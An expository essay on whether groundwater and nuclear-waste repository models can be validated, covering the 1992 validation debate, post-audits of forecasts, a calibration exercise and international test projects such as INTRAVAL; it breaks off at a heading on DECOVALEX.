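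The National Research Council's *Brine Inflow to Excavations in the Salado* (1996) reviews the evidence, much of it later than Konikow and Bredehoeft's paper. Darcy's law reproduced the general pattern of flow into boreholes, but only if the salt stored far more brine than its compressibility allowed. The chemistry of the brine also varied over tens of centimeters. If the pores had been connected, diffusion over 230 million years should have evened out such differences across hundreds of meters. The review suggested a compromise in which brine flows through thin beds of another mineral, anhydrite, while the salt between them is impermeable. *INTRAVAL Phase 2, test case WIPP-I Modelling brine migration in rock salt*, a Dutch simulation of pressure in sealed boreholes, favored Darcy's law for the salt too, provided that the model included the rock's deformation.

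In *Non-Salado Hydrology* (1996), a chapter on the rocks above the salt, the National Research Council committee warned that alternative conceptual models may differ little during a field test but a great deal over the life of a repository, so a short test may not distinguish between them.

The third case was the upper Coachella Valley, a desert basin in California where water managers had been adding Colorado River water to the aquifer since 1973. Reichard and Meadows (1992), in *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model*, ran a 1978 model of the valley with the actual pumping and recharge for 1979 to 1986. The model's water levels matched the real ones reasonably well through 1984 at most of the wells they checked. Then managers added much more water, and the model's water levels rose far more than the real ones.

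The modelers could make the model fit by cutting the recharge in those years by 30 to 40%, but gauges had recorded the releases, and local officials reported that no water had been lost downstream. They could also get a much better fit by changing the storage coefficient, which is the depth of water an aquifer takes up for each meter its water level rises. The old value near the recharge ponds was 0.02, so one meter of added water would raise the level by 50 meters. With the new values of 0.10 to 0.15, it would rise by 7 to 10 meters.

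The new values fit 1979 to 1984 slightly worse than the old value had. Reichard and Meadows thought both were right for their time, because the rising water had reached sediment that used to be dry and the aquifer had begun to behave differently. Calibrating to the earlier record could not have revealed this. Even the corrected model poorly predicted where the added water went. That water was saltier than the local groundwater, so they could follow it from well to well, and it moved much faster than in the model, which would be the more worrying failure for a repository.

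### The reply from de Marsily, Combes and Goblet

The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues, P. Combes and P. Goblet, replied the same year, in an exchange reconstructed in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023). They noted that groundwater flow models rest on mass balance and Darcy's law. Nobody seriously expects mass balance to fail. Darcy's law is an empirical observation that holds in a huge number of cases, and its rare failures hardly matter in most applications. So they thought it pointless to apply Popper's doubts to these foundations. The uncertain parts are the parameters and the geometry, meaning the arrangement of rock layers and boundaries. Modelers can test those by predicting data that they did not use in calibration. If the predictions fail, modelers revise the model, and if the predictions succeed, they have reason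 to trust it more.

This describes Coachella well. Testing the model on new data there exposed a wrong parameter, and nobody had to give up Darcy's law. It describes New Mexico less well, because the dispute there was over whether Darcy's law applies to undisturbed salt. De Marsily and his colleagues allowed for special cases, but some of the rocks that repository designers favor are special cases because water hardly moves through them.

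Mass balance is also less help than it seems. *How To Account For Groundwater Exchanges* quotes a 2001 remark by the hydrologist Keith Beven that nobody can currently verify the continuity equation, the formal statement of mass balance, for a whole catchment (the land that drains to one stream). Hydrologists cannot measure rainfall, evaporation, outflow and storage accurately enough to check that they balance. Even a model that conserves mass can send water to the wrong place, and a mass balance check would not reveal the error.

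In their *Reply to comment by G. de Marsily, P. Combes, and P. Goblet* (1992), Bredehoeft and Konikow said that calling models valid misled the public and made hydrogeologists look foolish to other scientists. But they agreed that checking old predictions after a few years was useful. By then, the two sides agreed on much of what a modeler should do. Both wanted tests on new data, and neither thought that passing a test gave certainty. Their disagreement over whether to call the result "validation" was about words, and Andréassian complains that neither side had defined the word precisely.

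The choice of words could still affect how readers understood a model. Bredehoeft and Konikow argued that caveats would not help, because the public has its own understanding of "validated". USGS managers agreed. In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (February 1993), they told staff to read the paper and use its terms in reports, such as "model evaluation" and "history matching". They also made the fair point that changing the term would not affect how much confidence a particular model deserved.

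Charles McCombie and Ian McKinley of Nagra, the Swiss radioactive waste organization, defended validation in 1993 in a practical sense, meaning that a model is good enough for the assessment that will use it. McCombie and other colleagues had argued in 1990 that a repository model is robust if its errors either have little effect on the result or make the repository look worse than it is. This considerably lowers the burden of proof. If a repository in salt would be safe even with brine flowing in steadily for centuries, a regulator does not have to know whether the salt's pores are connected. But someone still has to show that steady inflow is the worse case.

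### How hard a test should be

A larger disagreement remained over how much confidence a passed test justifies. De Marsily and his colleagues said that passing increases confidence, but that could mean a little or a lot. Petroleum engineers have a rule of thumb that a model matched to ten years of history can be trusted reasonably well for about the next ten. USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* gives a reason for limiting confidence in this way. When hydrologists check old forecasts, they commonly find that the original record was too short to reveal processes that became important later, under heavier pumping or other new demands.

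Failed tests are ambiguous too. Carrera et al. (1993) agreed that "classical" validation is impossible and noted that a very good model can give predictions far from the measurements if its parameters are very uncertain. They proposed choosing among models by several criteria, including the pattern of the errors and whether the calibrated parameters have reasonable values.

The hydrologist Vit Klemeš had already proposed four tests of graded difficulty in 1986. All of them keep some data out of calibration, but they differ in how far the test conditions are from the calibration conditions.

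| Klemeš's test | Data for calibration | Data for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | One period | Another period in the same catchment |
| Proxy-basin | One catchment | A neighboring catchment |
| Differential split-sample | Dry years, for example | Wet years in the same catchment |
| Proxy-basin differential | Dry years in one catchment | Wet years in a neighboring catchment |

The Coachella model roughly passed the easiest of these tests on the data for 1979 to 1984. It failed on the data for 1985 and 1986, which were more like a differential test. The first result might have been enough if the model's users had planned to keep recharging the aquifer at the old rate, but they needed the second to predict the effect of much more recharge. A repository modeler who expects a wetter climate likewise learns more from a model's performance in unusually wet years than from its performance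 in another ordinary decade.

Klemeš hoped his tests would discourage exaggerated claims, but he doubted that modelers would use them. Years later he wrote to Andréassian that he had expected people who marketed models to find excuses not to use the tests, because they knew their models would fail.

Jens Christian Refsgaard and J. Knudsen applied the scheme to three hydrological models in 1996 and defined validation more narrowly than either side had in 1992. They considered a model of a particular site validated if its predictions for a period not used in calibration fell within acceptable limits of error. They held that nobody can validate a general modeling system this way. Under their definition, a developer cannot cite a code's successes elsewhere as proof that it will work at a new site. Like Rykiel's definition, theirs cannot cover a repository's dose estimate.

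Beven preferred to ask when a model should be rejected. In his "limits of acceptability" approach, a hydrologist decides how large an error is tolerable, runs many versions of the model and keeps those whose errors stay within the limits. Several versions usually remain, and Beven recommends predicting with all of them and revising the set as new data arrive.

Suppose a hydrologist models the strip of aquifer from the previous section with recharge rates from 0.001 to 0.01 meters a year, and accepts any version that puts the water level at the divide between 45 and 55 meters above the river. Every recharge rate in that range is acceptable with a suitable transmissivity, and the accepted versions give travel times from the 1-kilometer point to the river of 2,300 to 23,000 years. Now suppose that measurements limit the outflow to between 10 and 20 cubic meters a year per meter of width. Recharge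 must then be between 0.001 and 0.002 meters a year, which narrows the travel times to between about 11,500 and 23,000 years. The hydrologist still can't pick one model, but the journey takes more than 10,000 years in all the remaining versions.

None of these versions includes a fast path through a few fractures, so their agreement does not rule one out.

*Algorithm for Model Validation* responds directly to Konikow and Bredehoeft with a more optimistic proposal. It calls their Popperian criticism "paralyzing" and treats validation as a measure of trust that rises or falls with each experiment, depending on how well the model fits the data and how new and relevant the data are. In practice this is close to Beven's approach, since both let evidence accumulate and neither ends in proof. The two differ mainly in attitude, but the difference has practical consequences when someone has to decide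 how much weight an experiment deserves for a prediction far outside its range.

### Explanation and prediction

Andréassian concludes that validation is "possible and necessary", and that people misunderstood each other because models have two kinds of merit. A model has explanatory power if its account of how the system works is sound, and predictive power if its forecasts are accurate. He wants modelers to judge the two separately. He borrows the distinction partly from the ecologist Hal Caswell, who pointed out in 1976 that a model can pass as a predictor but fail as a theory.

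A model can predict accurately without explaining the system correctly, or the reverse. Someone could fit a curve to ten years of water levels in a well and accurately predict the eleventh without knowing any geology. The Coachella model was based on sound physics but still missed the rise of 1985. De Marsily's confidence in mass balance and Darcy's law was about explanation, while his tests on unseen data were about prediction. Konikow and Bredehoeft's case histories show that a model can predict well while its explanation remains in doubt.

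Andréassian says his definition leans toward the outlook of surface hydrologists, who study rivers and can compare a forecast with the measured streamflow soon afterward. He would judge predictive power on data kept out of calibration, preferably data that require the model to extrapolate. A repository's dose estimate cannot be tested this way before licensing, so confidence in the estimate for later millennia has to come mostly from explanatory power, which is harder to check. The statistician Galit Shmueli, whom Andréassian cites, points out that anyone can see whether a predictive model was accurate, whereas explanatory models can never be confirmed and are harder to contradict.

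## Groundwater predictions checked against what happened

Many groundwater forecasts cover only ten or twenty years, so hydrologists can wait and compare them with measurements from wells. This comparison, called a post-audit, is a fairer test than splitting an old record into calibration and test data, because the modeler could not have adjusted the model to the later measurements. South Australia's environment department (DEW, 2024) checked a model this way against water levels not used to calibrate it.

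### Wrong inputs and wrong models

A forecast can miss because the model is wrong or because the modeler guessed wrongly about the future, usually about how much water people would pump. To separate the two, an auditor runs the old model again with the pumping that actually took place:

*total error = (forecast − rerun with actual pumping) + (rerun with actual pumping − measurement)*

The first bracket is the error from the guess about pumping, and the second is the error from the model plus any measurement errors. Suppose a model forecasts that the water level will fall 30 meters, the rerun gives 22 meters, and the level actually falls 20. Then 8 meters of the 10-meter error came from the guess, and 2 came from the model and any measurement errors.

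The bracketed terms can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, as they did in Nebraska's Blue River basin. In 1965 hydrologists used an electric analog, a circuit whose voltages stand for water levels, to forecast how far irrigation would lower the water table there by 1982. According to USGS's *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time*, the forecast declines were somewhat similar in size to the measured ones. But Alley and Emery (1986), in *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska*, found that the modelers had assumed too little pumping and still overestimated the declines, so with the actual pumping the forecast would have been much too large.

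The storage coefficients were probably too low, so each liter pumped lowered the model's water table too far. In the model, almost all the pumped water came from storage in the aquifer, but some of it seems to have actually come from elsewhere, including streams. Anyone who used the model to protect those streams would have been misled, even though its water levels looked passable. By 1965, irrigation had significantly lowered the water table only in the north of the basin, so the modelers had little evidence of how the aquifer would respond to heavy pumping.

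A 1968 groundwater model for central Arizona predicted changes in water level poorly, even though it was calibrated on about 40 years of data. The model covered the basins of the Salt River and lower Santa Cruz River, and used data from 1923 to 1964 to predict changes for 1965 to 1974. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compared the predictions with the record from 77 wells and found a poor correlation. The predicted declines exceeded the real ones by 73 feet (22 meters) on average. The errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet, so correcting every prediction for the average error would still have left typical errors of about that size.

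The modeler's error in total pumping was large enough to account for the 73 feet. Pumping errors did not explain the scatter, though, because the worst predictions were not where the pumping estimates were worst. Konikow suspected the model itself, which treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and ignored land subsidence, in which sediment compacts and squeezes out water as the pressure drops.

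Modelers of the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota predicted that leakage from the aquifer above would replace 98 to 99% of the water pumped out. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* examined the record from 1976 to 1998, when water levels fell by more than 44 feet on average, and estimated that leakage had replaced 33%. Another 35 to 53% had flowed in sideways through the aquifer, and the rest came from storage or bedrock. The audit attributed the error to an inadequate conceptual model and to model boundaries that cut off part of the groundwater system. It also concluded that the model would have been considered good given the data available when it was built.

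The forecast most like a repository calculation concerned salt dissolved in groundwater. Irrigation water carries salt into the aquifer along the Arkansas River in southeastern Colorado. Modelers calibrated a transport model of an 11-mile stretch of the valley on measurements from 1971 and 1972. They predicted that if irrigation continued as before, salinity would rise by 2 to 3% a year, or between a fifth and a third over ten years. Konikow and Person (1985), in *Assessment of long-term salinity changes in an irrigated stream-aquifer system*, compared samples from the winters of 1972 and 1982 and found no significant net change. The few older measurements, going back to 1895, suggested that salinity had leveled off long before. The prediction was wrong because the river happened to be getting saltier during the calibration year, and the model projected that short-term fluctuation forward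 as a trend.

In their 1992 review, *The role of the post audit in model validation*, Anderson and Woessner examined five audits and attributed the poor predictions partly to mistaken conceptual models and partly to wrong assumptions about future stresses such as pumping.

### Forecasts that came close

In *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model*, Person and Konikow (1986) found that the Colorado model's predicted water levels for 1971 to 1982 did agree well with the measured ones, so a single year of data had been enough to calibrate the flow of water. They estimated that calibrating the movement of salt would take at least four years of data. After they improved the model and gave it the river's actual salinity, its average groundwater salinity for 1982 came within 3% of the measured value. This is good evidence that the revised model represents the valley's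 salt reasonably well, but the result was not a forecast, because they already knew the measured value and no one in 1973 could have known the river's future salinity.

Groundwater predictions for a Danish motorway were more clearly successful. Engineers planned to run the road through Silkeborg in excavations that reached below the water table, so they needed to know how much water they would have to pump out. According to GEUS (2019), the Geological Survey of Denmark and Greenland, the design work ran from 2010 to 2013 and construction from 2013 to 2016. In *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions*, Kidmose, Troldborg and Refsgaard (2023) compared the original model with the construction records and found that the predicted volumes were close to what the contractors pumped.

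They treated the comparison as one of Klemeš's differential split-sample tests, since the calibration data included no such pumping. The model passed, though it was not especially accurate in other respects. Its typical error in reproducing recorded water levels was 2.4 meters. The calibration data also barely constrained the conductivity of the glacial clay, whose 95% range covered 25 powers of ten. Evidently the pumped volume did not depend much on the clay's conductivity. This supports Parker's advice to ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose.

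The audit found one fault, which was that the engineers' original model gave the right answer but understated the uncertainty. Kidmose and colleagues discovered this by building two revised models and estimating the uncertainty again. Both models used geology corrected from the slopes that the excavators had exposed, and one was also calibrated to the pumping data. The same fault could do more harm in a repository assessment, because a few runs with high doses can dominate DOE's mean dose, and those runs may be missing if the parameter ranges are too narrow.

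A recent audit also reported success, but it is harder to judge because it was written for a law firm on the plaintiffs' side of a lawsuit. People who had lived at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, sued over contaminated drinking water. A federal health agency had modeled the spread of one contaminant, tetrachloroethylene, from 1951 to 1994. The solvent came from a dry cleaner next to the base's Tarawa Terrace housing area. In *Tarawa Terrace Flow and Transport Model Post-Audit*, Jones and Davis (2024) extended the model to 2008 and compared its results with samples from monitoring wells. They used the actual rainfall and pumping for those years, so the comparison tested the model rather than forecasts of rainfall and pumping.

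The mean error was only 21 micrograms per liter, and Jones and Davis concluded that the model was reliable for general trends. But overestimates and underestimates cancel out in a mean error. The mean absolute error, which ignores the sign, was 334 micrograms per liter.

Some of that error probably did not come from the model. One well gave 280 micrograms per liter in January 2002 and 6,900 three months later, and no model with 50-foot cells could reproduce such a jump. A government expert still objected that the model was biased high, and he found mistakes in the audit. In *Rebuttal Report Regarding Tarawa Terrace Flow and Transport Model Post-Audit*, Jones and Davis (2025) corrected the mistakes, which raised the mean error to 48, but they kept their conclusion.

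The health agency had built the model to estimate monthly average concentrations for a study of disease, but the plaintiffs wanted to use it to work out what individuals had drunk. The United States, the defendant, argued that a model valid for one purpose is not necessarily valid for another.

### The 1988 calibration exercise

Audits of real aquifers leave some doubt about the cause of an error, because nobody knows the true conductivity of the rock. David Freyberg removed that doubt by using an invented aquifer. He gave nine groups of graduate students its exact outline, its boundaries, all the pumping rates and error-free water levels from 16 observation wells. The students estimated its conductivity and recharge, then forecast the water levels at six pumping wells after a new lining in the river channel nearly cut the river off from the aquifer.

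All nine groups matched the observation wells closely, with typical errors of 0.06 to 0.37 meters. Their forecasts were off by 1.26 to 7.96 meters, and the groups with the best fit did not have the best forecasts. One cause was point calibration, in which a modeler changes the conductivity around each well until the model matches that well, whether or not the result makes geological sense.

In *Revisiting “An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction” After 30 Years* (2019), Hunt, Fienen and White rebuilt the aquifer and repeated the exercise with software that adjusts the parameters automatically. The errors below are root-mean-square values in meters.

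| Method | Error in fitted water levels | Error in forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Student groups in 1988, by hand | 0.06–0.37 | 1.26–7.96 |
| One conductivity, water levels only | 0.48–0.49 | 2.52–4.11 |
| The same, plus one measurement of flow | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 70 conductivities, with a preference for uniform rock | 0.000 | 0.29 |
| 70 conductivities, without that preference | 0.000 | 1.32 |

Given only water levels, the software did no better than the students. Its estimates of conductivity and recharge varied with its starting values, and all of them fit about equally well. As with the two aquifers that had identical water levels, the levels in the wells depended only on the ratio of recharge to transmissivity. That ratio was not enough to predict the rise in the water table after the river was lined, because the rise also depended on how much water had to drain from the aquifer. Adding a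 single flow measurement largely solved the problem. The software then estimated recharge to within 0.2% of the true value, although the fit to the water levels became slightly worse.

The last two rows are more worrying. Both models also used the flow measurement and matched the wells almost perfectly, yet one had more than four times the forecast error of the other. The worse model achieved a very slightly better fit by using conductivities between 0.94 and 32.5 meters a day, when the true ones lay between 2.6 and 10.4. The software was compensating for a mistake in the shape of the aquifer's base, which Hunt and colleagues had estimated from a few wells, as the students would have had to. It was not fitting noise, because the invented measurements contained no errors. A modeler who knew the local geology might have found the extreme values suspicious, but the problem could not be seen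 from how closely the model fit the measurements.

Hunt and colleagues also calculated uncertainty ranges for the six forecasts. The model with one conductivity was so oversimplified that only three of the true values fell inside its ranges, while all six fell inside the ranges of the more flexible models. The modern methods therefore improved both the forecasts and the estimates of their error, but the modelers already knew the aquifer's boundaries and physics. Better software would not have revealed the major source of water missing from the Sundre modelers' conceptual model.

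### From decades to millennia

Audits that find a prediction wrong are more informative about repositories than audits that find it right. The modelers in Colorado calibrated their model during an unrepresentative year, and those in North Dakota set a model boundary that excluded part of the system. Someone modeling Yucca Mountain could make either mistake, and waiting longer would not correct it. A prediction that holds for ten years has been tested only on what can change noticeably in that time.

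Most audits measure water levels, so they test predictions of pressure and leave out much of what matters for a dose. Pumping can change the pressure across kilometers of aquifer within years, while the water itself barely moves. On the hypothetical 18-kilometer journey from the repository to the well, the water would move 1 meter in ten years if it flowed through a tenth of the rock and 100 meters if it flowed through only a few fractures. A ten-year tracer test with a sampling well 50 meters away could therefore detect the fast flow, if the well met one of those fractures. It could not show that slow flow would stay slow over the other 17,950 meters, or that the rock and the climate will be the same when the water gets there.

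There are also few audits to generalize from. Kidmose and colleagues, who did theirs partly because such studies are rare, cite about ten earlier ones, and the predictions failed in several of them. Even if all ten had been clear successes and the models had been a random sample of groundwater models, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

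The audited models are also not a random sample. Audits require sites where somebody kept measuring, usually because people were pumping a lot of water or cleaning up pollution. For example, *A post audit of a model-designed ground water extraction system* (Andersen and Lu, 2003) audited a model that engineers had used to design a treatment system at a military ammunition facility. Farmers and cities change their pumping in ways hydrologists cannot foresee, which ruined the average prediction in Arizona. Repository designers prefer sites that people disturb less, and regulators can specify assumptions about some human behavior instead of asking for a forecast. In this respect, the audits probably make repository models look worse than they are. The best-known failures also involve models from the 1960s and 1970s, which used far less data and computing power than DOE's.

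*Anthropogenic influences on groundwater* (2017) describes how pumping from a private well near the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant lowered water levels in the plant's monitoring wells. A model of the area reproduced most of the measured drops to within 5 meters over nine months of pumping. But the modelers had to infer the pumping rate from the fit, and they got 30 gallons a minute from the average of 100 versions of the model and 79 from the version that fit best. The comparison supports the model's general picture of the aquifer but leaves the pumping rate uncertain by a factor of more than two.

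Other differences make the audits too favorable to repository models. Water levels are the easiest thing to predict, but a repository's dose depends on dissolved contaminants, which hydrologists predicted less well in Colorado. At Camp Lejeune, the health agency aimed to match each measured concentration to within a factor of about three, but missed for 53% of the measurements used for calibration.

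DOE's margin below the dose limits is wide enough to absorb an error of that size. Jones and Davis add that a supply well draws water from a large part of the aquifer, which evens out local differences. The well in the dose calculation would do the same, but it would not correct for an error that affects the whole aquifer, such as a fast path missing from the model.

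## International projects that tested repository models, from INTRACOIN to INTRAVAL

Post-audits rarely cover the kinds of rock that repository designers prefer, and regulators who expected license applications wanted tests in granite, clay, salt and unsaturated rock. In 1980 the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), which would have to review a repository in Sweden, began organizing an international study of models that calculate how radionuclides move through rock. Researchers had worked on such models at separate sites since the 1970s and, according to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2020), had come to see the benefits of sharing experience and comparing approaches.

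### From comparing codes to testing models

The first project, INTRACOIN (1981–1986), mainly checked the accuracy of computer codes for radionuclide transport. HYDROCOIN (1984–1990) did the same for groundwater flow. Its teams also compared some models with experiments and studied how much the results depended on uncertain parameters. Larsson, Pers and colleagues (2019) recall in *The International INTRAVAL Project* that participants were interested in validation from the start but soon realized it would take several steps.

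Comparing codes is a form of verification. If two codes give different answers to the same equations, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement between them is not evidence that the equations describe the rock correctly.

INTRAVAL (1987–1993) tested models against experiments. Twenty-two organizations from 12 countries took part in the first phase and 23 from 13 countries in the second, including regulators and the organizations responsible for disposal. They worked on 18 test cases, from granite cores a few centimeters long to a uranium deposit in northern Australia. In the first phase, they relied heavily on laboratory experiments and tried to identify the processes at work. In the second, they used only field sites, where the structure of the rock was a further unknown. Yucca Mountain was listed for the second phase, but the work on it never led to a final report.

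SKI's *INTRAVAL Progress Report No. 5* (1990) describes a three-part validation procedure drawn up by a committee. Modelers had to understand the processes and the structure of the system, compare their calculations with experiments, and publish the work so that other scientists could look for mistakes. The committee warned against fitting curves without understanding them. It also held that a model can be validated only for a given process or site, within a stated range of conditions. So the largest validation project in the field had already given up part of the claim that Oreskes and her coauthors attacked in *Science* four years later. They would still have objected to calling a model validated for a particular site, which the committee allowed.

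### Clay cores

For one case, Britain's Harwell Laboratory measured how iodide, deuterium and tritium moved through pieces of clay a few centimeters long from one borehole. Water barely flows through such clay, so dissolved substances spread mostly by diffusion, from higher to lower concentration. In some experiments, the laboratory added a tracer to one side of the sample and recorded its rising concentration on the other.

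*Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment* (Davis, Olague and Goodrich, 1991), from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a method for judging whether a mismatch between model and measurements comes from wrong parameters or from a wrong model structure, meaning the concept and equations. The modeler first finds the best-fitting parameters, then subtracts the model's results from the measurements. If the differences, called residuals, are random, they could come from measurement error, but a systematic trend suggests that the structure is wrong. For example, if some tracer diffuses into dead-end pores that the model lacks, the measured concentrations will fall below the model's curve at late times, whatever parameters the modeler chooses.

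The made-up residuals below are differences in arrival time, in hours, at six levels of concentration. A real test would need more of them.

| Model | Residuals | Average size of error | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −3, −3, +3, −3, +3 | 3 hours | No clear trend, structure accepted |
| B | +3, +3, +3, −3, −3, −3 | 3 hours | Trend, structure rejected |
| C | +3, +3, +3, +3, +3, +3 | 3 hours | No trend, structure accepted |

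All three models fit equally well by the usual measure, but only B fails the test. Model C passes although the tracer always arrives three hours later than the model predicts. The INTRAVAL participants concluded that the test did not catch constant errors. Davis and his coauthors would check for those separately, by seeing whether the predicted and measured curves overlap once the uncertainties are included.

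The Sandia team applied the test to iodide in two of the clay samples and rejected the model's structure for one but accepted it for the other. Diffusion presumably follows the same physics in two pieces of clay from the same borehole, so either the samples differed in some way that the model left out or the test was not very reliable.

Other teams disagreed about the same experiments. Wijland and Hassanizadeh (1990), in *INTRAVAL test-case 1A. Radionuclide Migration in Clay Samples by Diffusion and Advection*, used both a simple model and one with a second set of pores. SKI reports that their Dutch institute could fit two kinds of experiment with the same parameters only after adding the second set. A Japanese team also found that no single porosity and diffusion coefficient would fit both. But a team from Barcelona concluded that a simple model could explain all the data, and that nobody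 could reliably estimate the extra parameters of a more complex one.

The Barcelona team then looked for an experiment that could distinguish between the two models. It simulated a proposed experiment with one model and tried to fit the other model to the simulated results. If the fit was good, the experiment could not distinguish between them. The team varied the length of the tracer pulse, the flow rate and the size of the reservoir, but none of the pulse designs it tried worked.

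Davis and colleagues would call a model that passes a test "not invalid", much as a jury finds a defendant not guilty without declaring him innocent. They accept that deciding how close a match must be to pass is subjective.

### The Las Cruces trench

In the desert near Las Cruces, New Mexico, experimenters dug a trench 26.5 meters long and 6 meters deep to map the soil and install instruments. In the last experiment there, they watered a strip beside the trench for 70 days at 1.82 centimeters a day, adding tritium for about two weeks. Using the instruments, they accounted for the applied water to within 1%. They gave the modelers the soil data but withheld the results until the modelers had submitted their predictions. According to Larsson and colleagues, this was the only case in the second phase in which teams made predictions before seeing the results.

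The simplest models treated the soil as uniform, while the most detailed divided it into a grid of 3,621 zones. The most detailed model gave the most accurate water contents on one measure, but no model was consistently best. All but one predicted too little additional water below 3 meters, and none accurately reproduced a dry layer in the soil. Their predictions of how far the water spread were closer to one another than to the experimental results, so the models probably shared a bias. Agreement among independent teams can therefore be poor evidence that their predictions are right.

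A regulator might accept a model that errs on the safe side, for example by predicting that contaminants will arrive earlier than they do. Only one of the Las Cruces models erred this way for water down to 4 meters, and different models did so for tritium, so a model that is cautious about water is not necessarily cautious about the contaminants it carries.

NRC and SKI's *Regulatory Perspectives on Model Validation in High-Level Radioactive Waste Management Programs* (1999) describes a statistical test that Luis and McLaughlin had proposed for models of the trench. The test starts from the null hypothesis that the model's error is negligible, and rejects the model if the measurements would be too improbable under that hypothesis. The tester can choose how often to reject a good model, but Luis and McLaughlin noted that their method could not give the probability of accepting a false one.

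For example, suppose someone takes 25 independent readings of water content, each with a random error of about 5 percentage points. Their average has a random error of about 1 point (5 ÷ √25). The tester rejects any model whose average residual is more than 2 points from zero, or more than 1 point in a stricter version of the test.

| True bias of the model | Chance of passing, 2-point limit | Chance of passing, 1-point limit |
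|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 68% |
| 1 point | 84% | 48% |
| 3 points | 16% | 2% |

The chance of accepting a false model could be 84% or 16%, depending on the model's bias, and a tester who already knew the bias would not need the test. The stricter limit accepts fewer false models but rejects almost a third of good ones. NRC and SKI warn that a regulator anxious to avoid accepting false models may set criteria so strict that good models fail too. For the later Las Cruces experiment, the teams did not use standard tests of this kind, because the prediction errors did not clearly follow any of the usual distributions.

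### Why the data could not settle more

Some INTRAVAL experiments did distinguish between rival models. In Switzerland, researchers forced water containing uranium through small cores of granite and gneiss. A Harwell team calibrated three models on the early measurements from each core and predicted the later ones. The best model included matrix diffusion, in which dissolved atoms move from the flowing water into still water in the pores of the surrounding rock. This is good evidence for matrix diffusion, at least in pieces of rock up to 5 centimeters long.

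Matrix diffusion could delay radionuclides for a long time around a repository, so it would be useful to confirm it on a larger scale. The Swedish waste company SKB ran tracer tests in a large fracture zone at Finnsjön, and Andersson and Winberg (1994) edited the summary of INTRAVAL's work on them. Teams successfully fitted different kinds of model to the results. Most eventually agreed that matrix diffusion had little or no effect in these tests because pumping made the water move so fast.

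The difficulty is hard to avoid because experimenters have to speed up the water to get results in a reasonable time. The distance that atoms diffuse into still water grows roughly with the square root of time. If a tracer gets 1 millimeter into the rock in four days, it needs a million times as long, about 11,000 years, to get 1 meter in. A process too slow to notice in the test could therefore be the main influence on how atoms move from a repository. When five teams extrapolated models based on the Finnsjön data to a larger scale, four got fairly similar results, but the fifth, whose model included matrix diffusion and a mixing zone, got a different result.

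At the old Stripa iron mine in Sweden, experimenters covered the ceiling and upper walls of a tunnel with about 350 plastic sheets to catch water seeping from the granite. Two-thirds of the tunnel was dry, and twelve sheets caught half the water. They injected tracers into the rock above and collected what came through. Several models with very different assumptions reproduced most of the trends, but none explained why so much tracer went missing. One tracer had traveled about 150 meters parallel to the tunnel. Larsson and colleagues doubt that the models could have predicted the observations they reproduced.

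According to NRC and SKI's summary, the final report on the first phase of INTRAVAL concluded that experimental data were often not enough to distinguish between models. Calibration was often the only practical way to obtain parameters for long-term predictions, and the values depended on which measure of fit the modeler chose. Software could calculate a confidence interval for each parameter, but the interval was meaningful only if the model was correct.

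When rival models fit equally well, the participants proposed extrapolating all of them to repository conditions and treating the spread of the results as a practical indication of the uncertainty, much as in Beven's approach. At Finnsjön, this would have shown that matrix diffusion might be important, which the tracer tests did not reveal. But if the models share a bias, as they seem to have done at Las Cruces, the spread is only a lower limit on the uncertainty.

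Because experiments are short, INTRAVAL tested models against natural analogues, sites where a similar process has gone on for a very long time. At Koongarra in Australia's Alligator Rivers region, weathering had spread uranium about 80 meters downslope from an ore body. Two INTRAVAL teams calculated that the uranium had been moving for between half a million and a few million years, which agreed reasonably well with separate evidence from the landscape. Even a simple model reproduced the distance fairly well with plausible parameters. This is some of the best evidence in the project that such models can work over very long periods. But the teams knew where the uranium had ended up and had to make assumptions about the past climate, so they could not call the simple models validated in a strict sense.

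The INTRAVAL participants concluded that nobody could prove a model adequate for the distant future. In 1996 a committee that reviewed both phases went further than its predecessor and said there is no such thing as a validated model. It described validation as mainly a way to build confidence, and NRC and SKI staff later proposed a regulatory strategy along those lines.

### Expert judgment and the biosphere

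The International Stripa Project (1980–1992) used a different criterion for validation. Its organizers considered a model validated for a given use if a group of recognized experts found its representation of the site acceptable. Teams predicted the results of two experiments in the mine without knowing the outcomes. According to NRC and SKI, the experts then judged whether the predicted values were of the right order of magnitude, whether the predicted patterns were reasonable, whether the approach was useful for this kind of rock, and whether the data it needed could be collected in a reasonable time.

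Writing the questions down made the judgment easier to inspect than a verdict of "good agreement" alone. It also answers the question Oreskes and colleagues put to Tsang about who decides what is acceptable, although critics of a repository may not trust the experts. The first question is a weak test, because a prediction of the right order of magnitude could still be wrong by a factor of several, which is tolerable only where the safety margin is large.

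CHEMVAL (1987–1990) tested chemical models of the water around waste. The models gave reliable estimates for three of four test systems when used within their known limits. Models that combined the chemistry with water flow did worse. Teams reproduced laboratory experiments only by fitting these models afterward, and the participants did not consider them validated to any extent.

The widest disagreements were in BIOMOVS (1986–1996), which studied how radionuclides pass through soil, water and food to people. DOE's ERMYN model simulates this process at the end of the Yucca Mountain calculation. Even groups working from the same description of a situation interpreted it differently and chose different parameters, and their predictions could be far apart. More complex models did not always reduce the uncertainty, because the site data to support them were missing. Participants were much more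 confident in near-term predictions for well-studied radionuclides such as iodine-131 and cesium-137. Far-future predictions for long-lived radionuclides were uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

An error of two orders of magnitude would use up DOE's margin below either dose limit, although the rules remove part of this uncertainty by setting assumptions about where future people live and what they eat.

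### DECOVALEX and the 2026 fracture test

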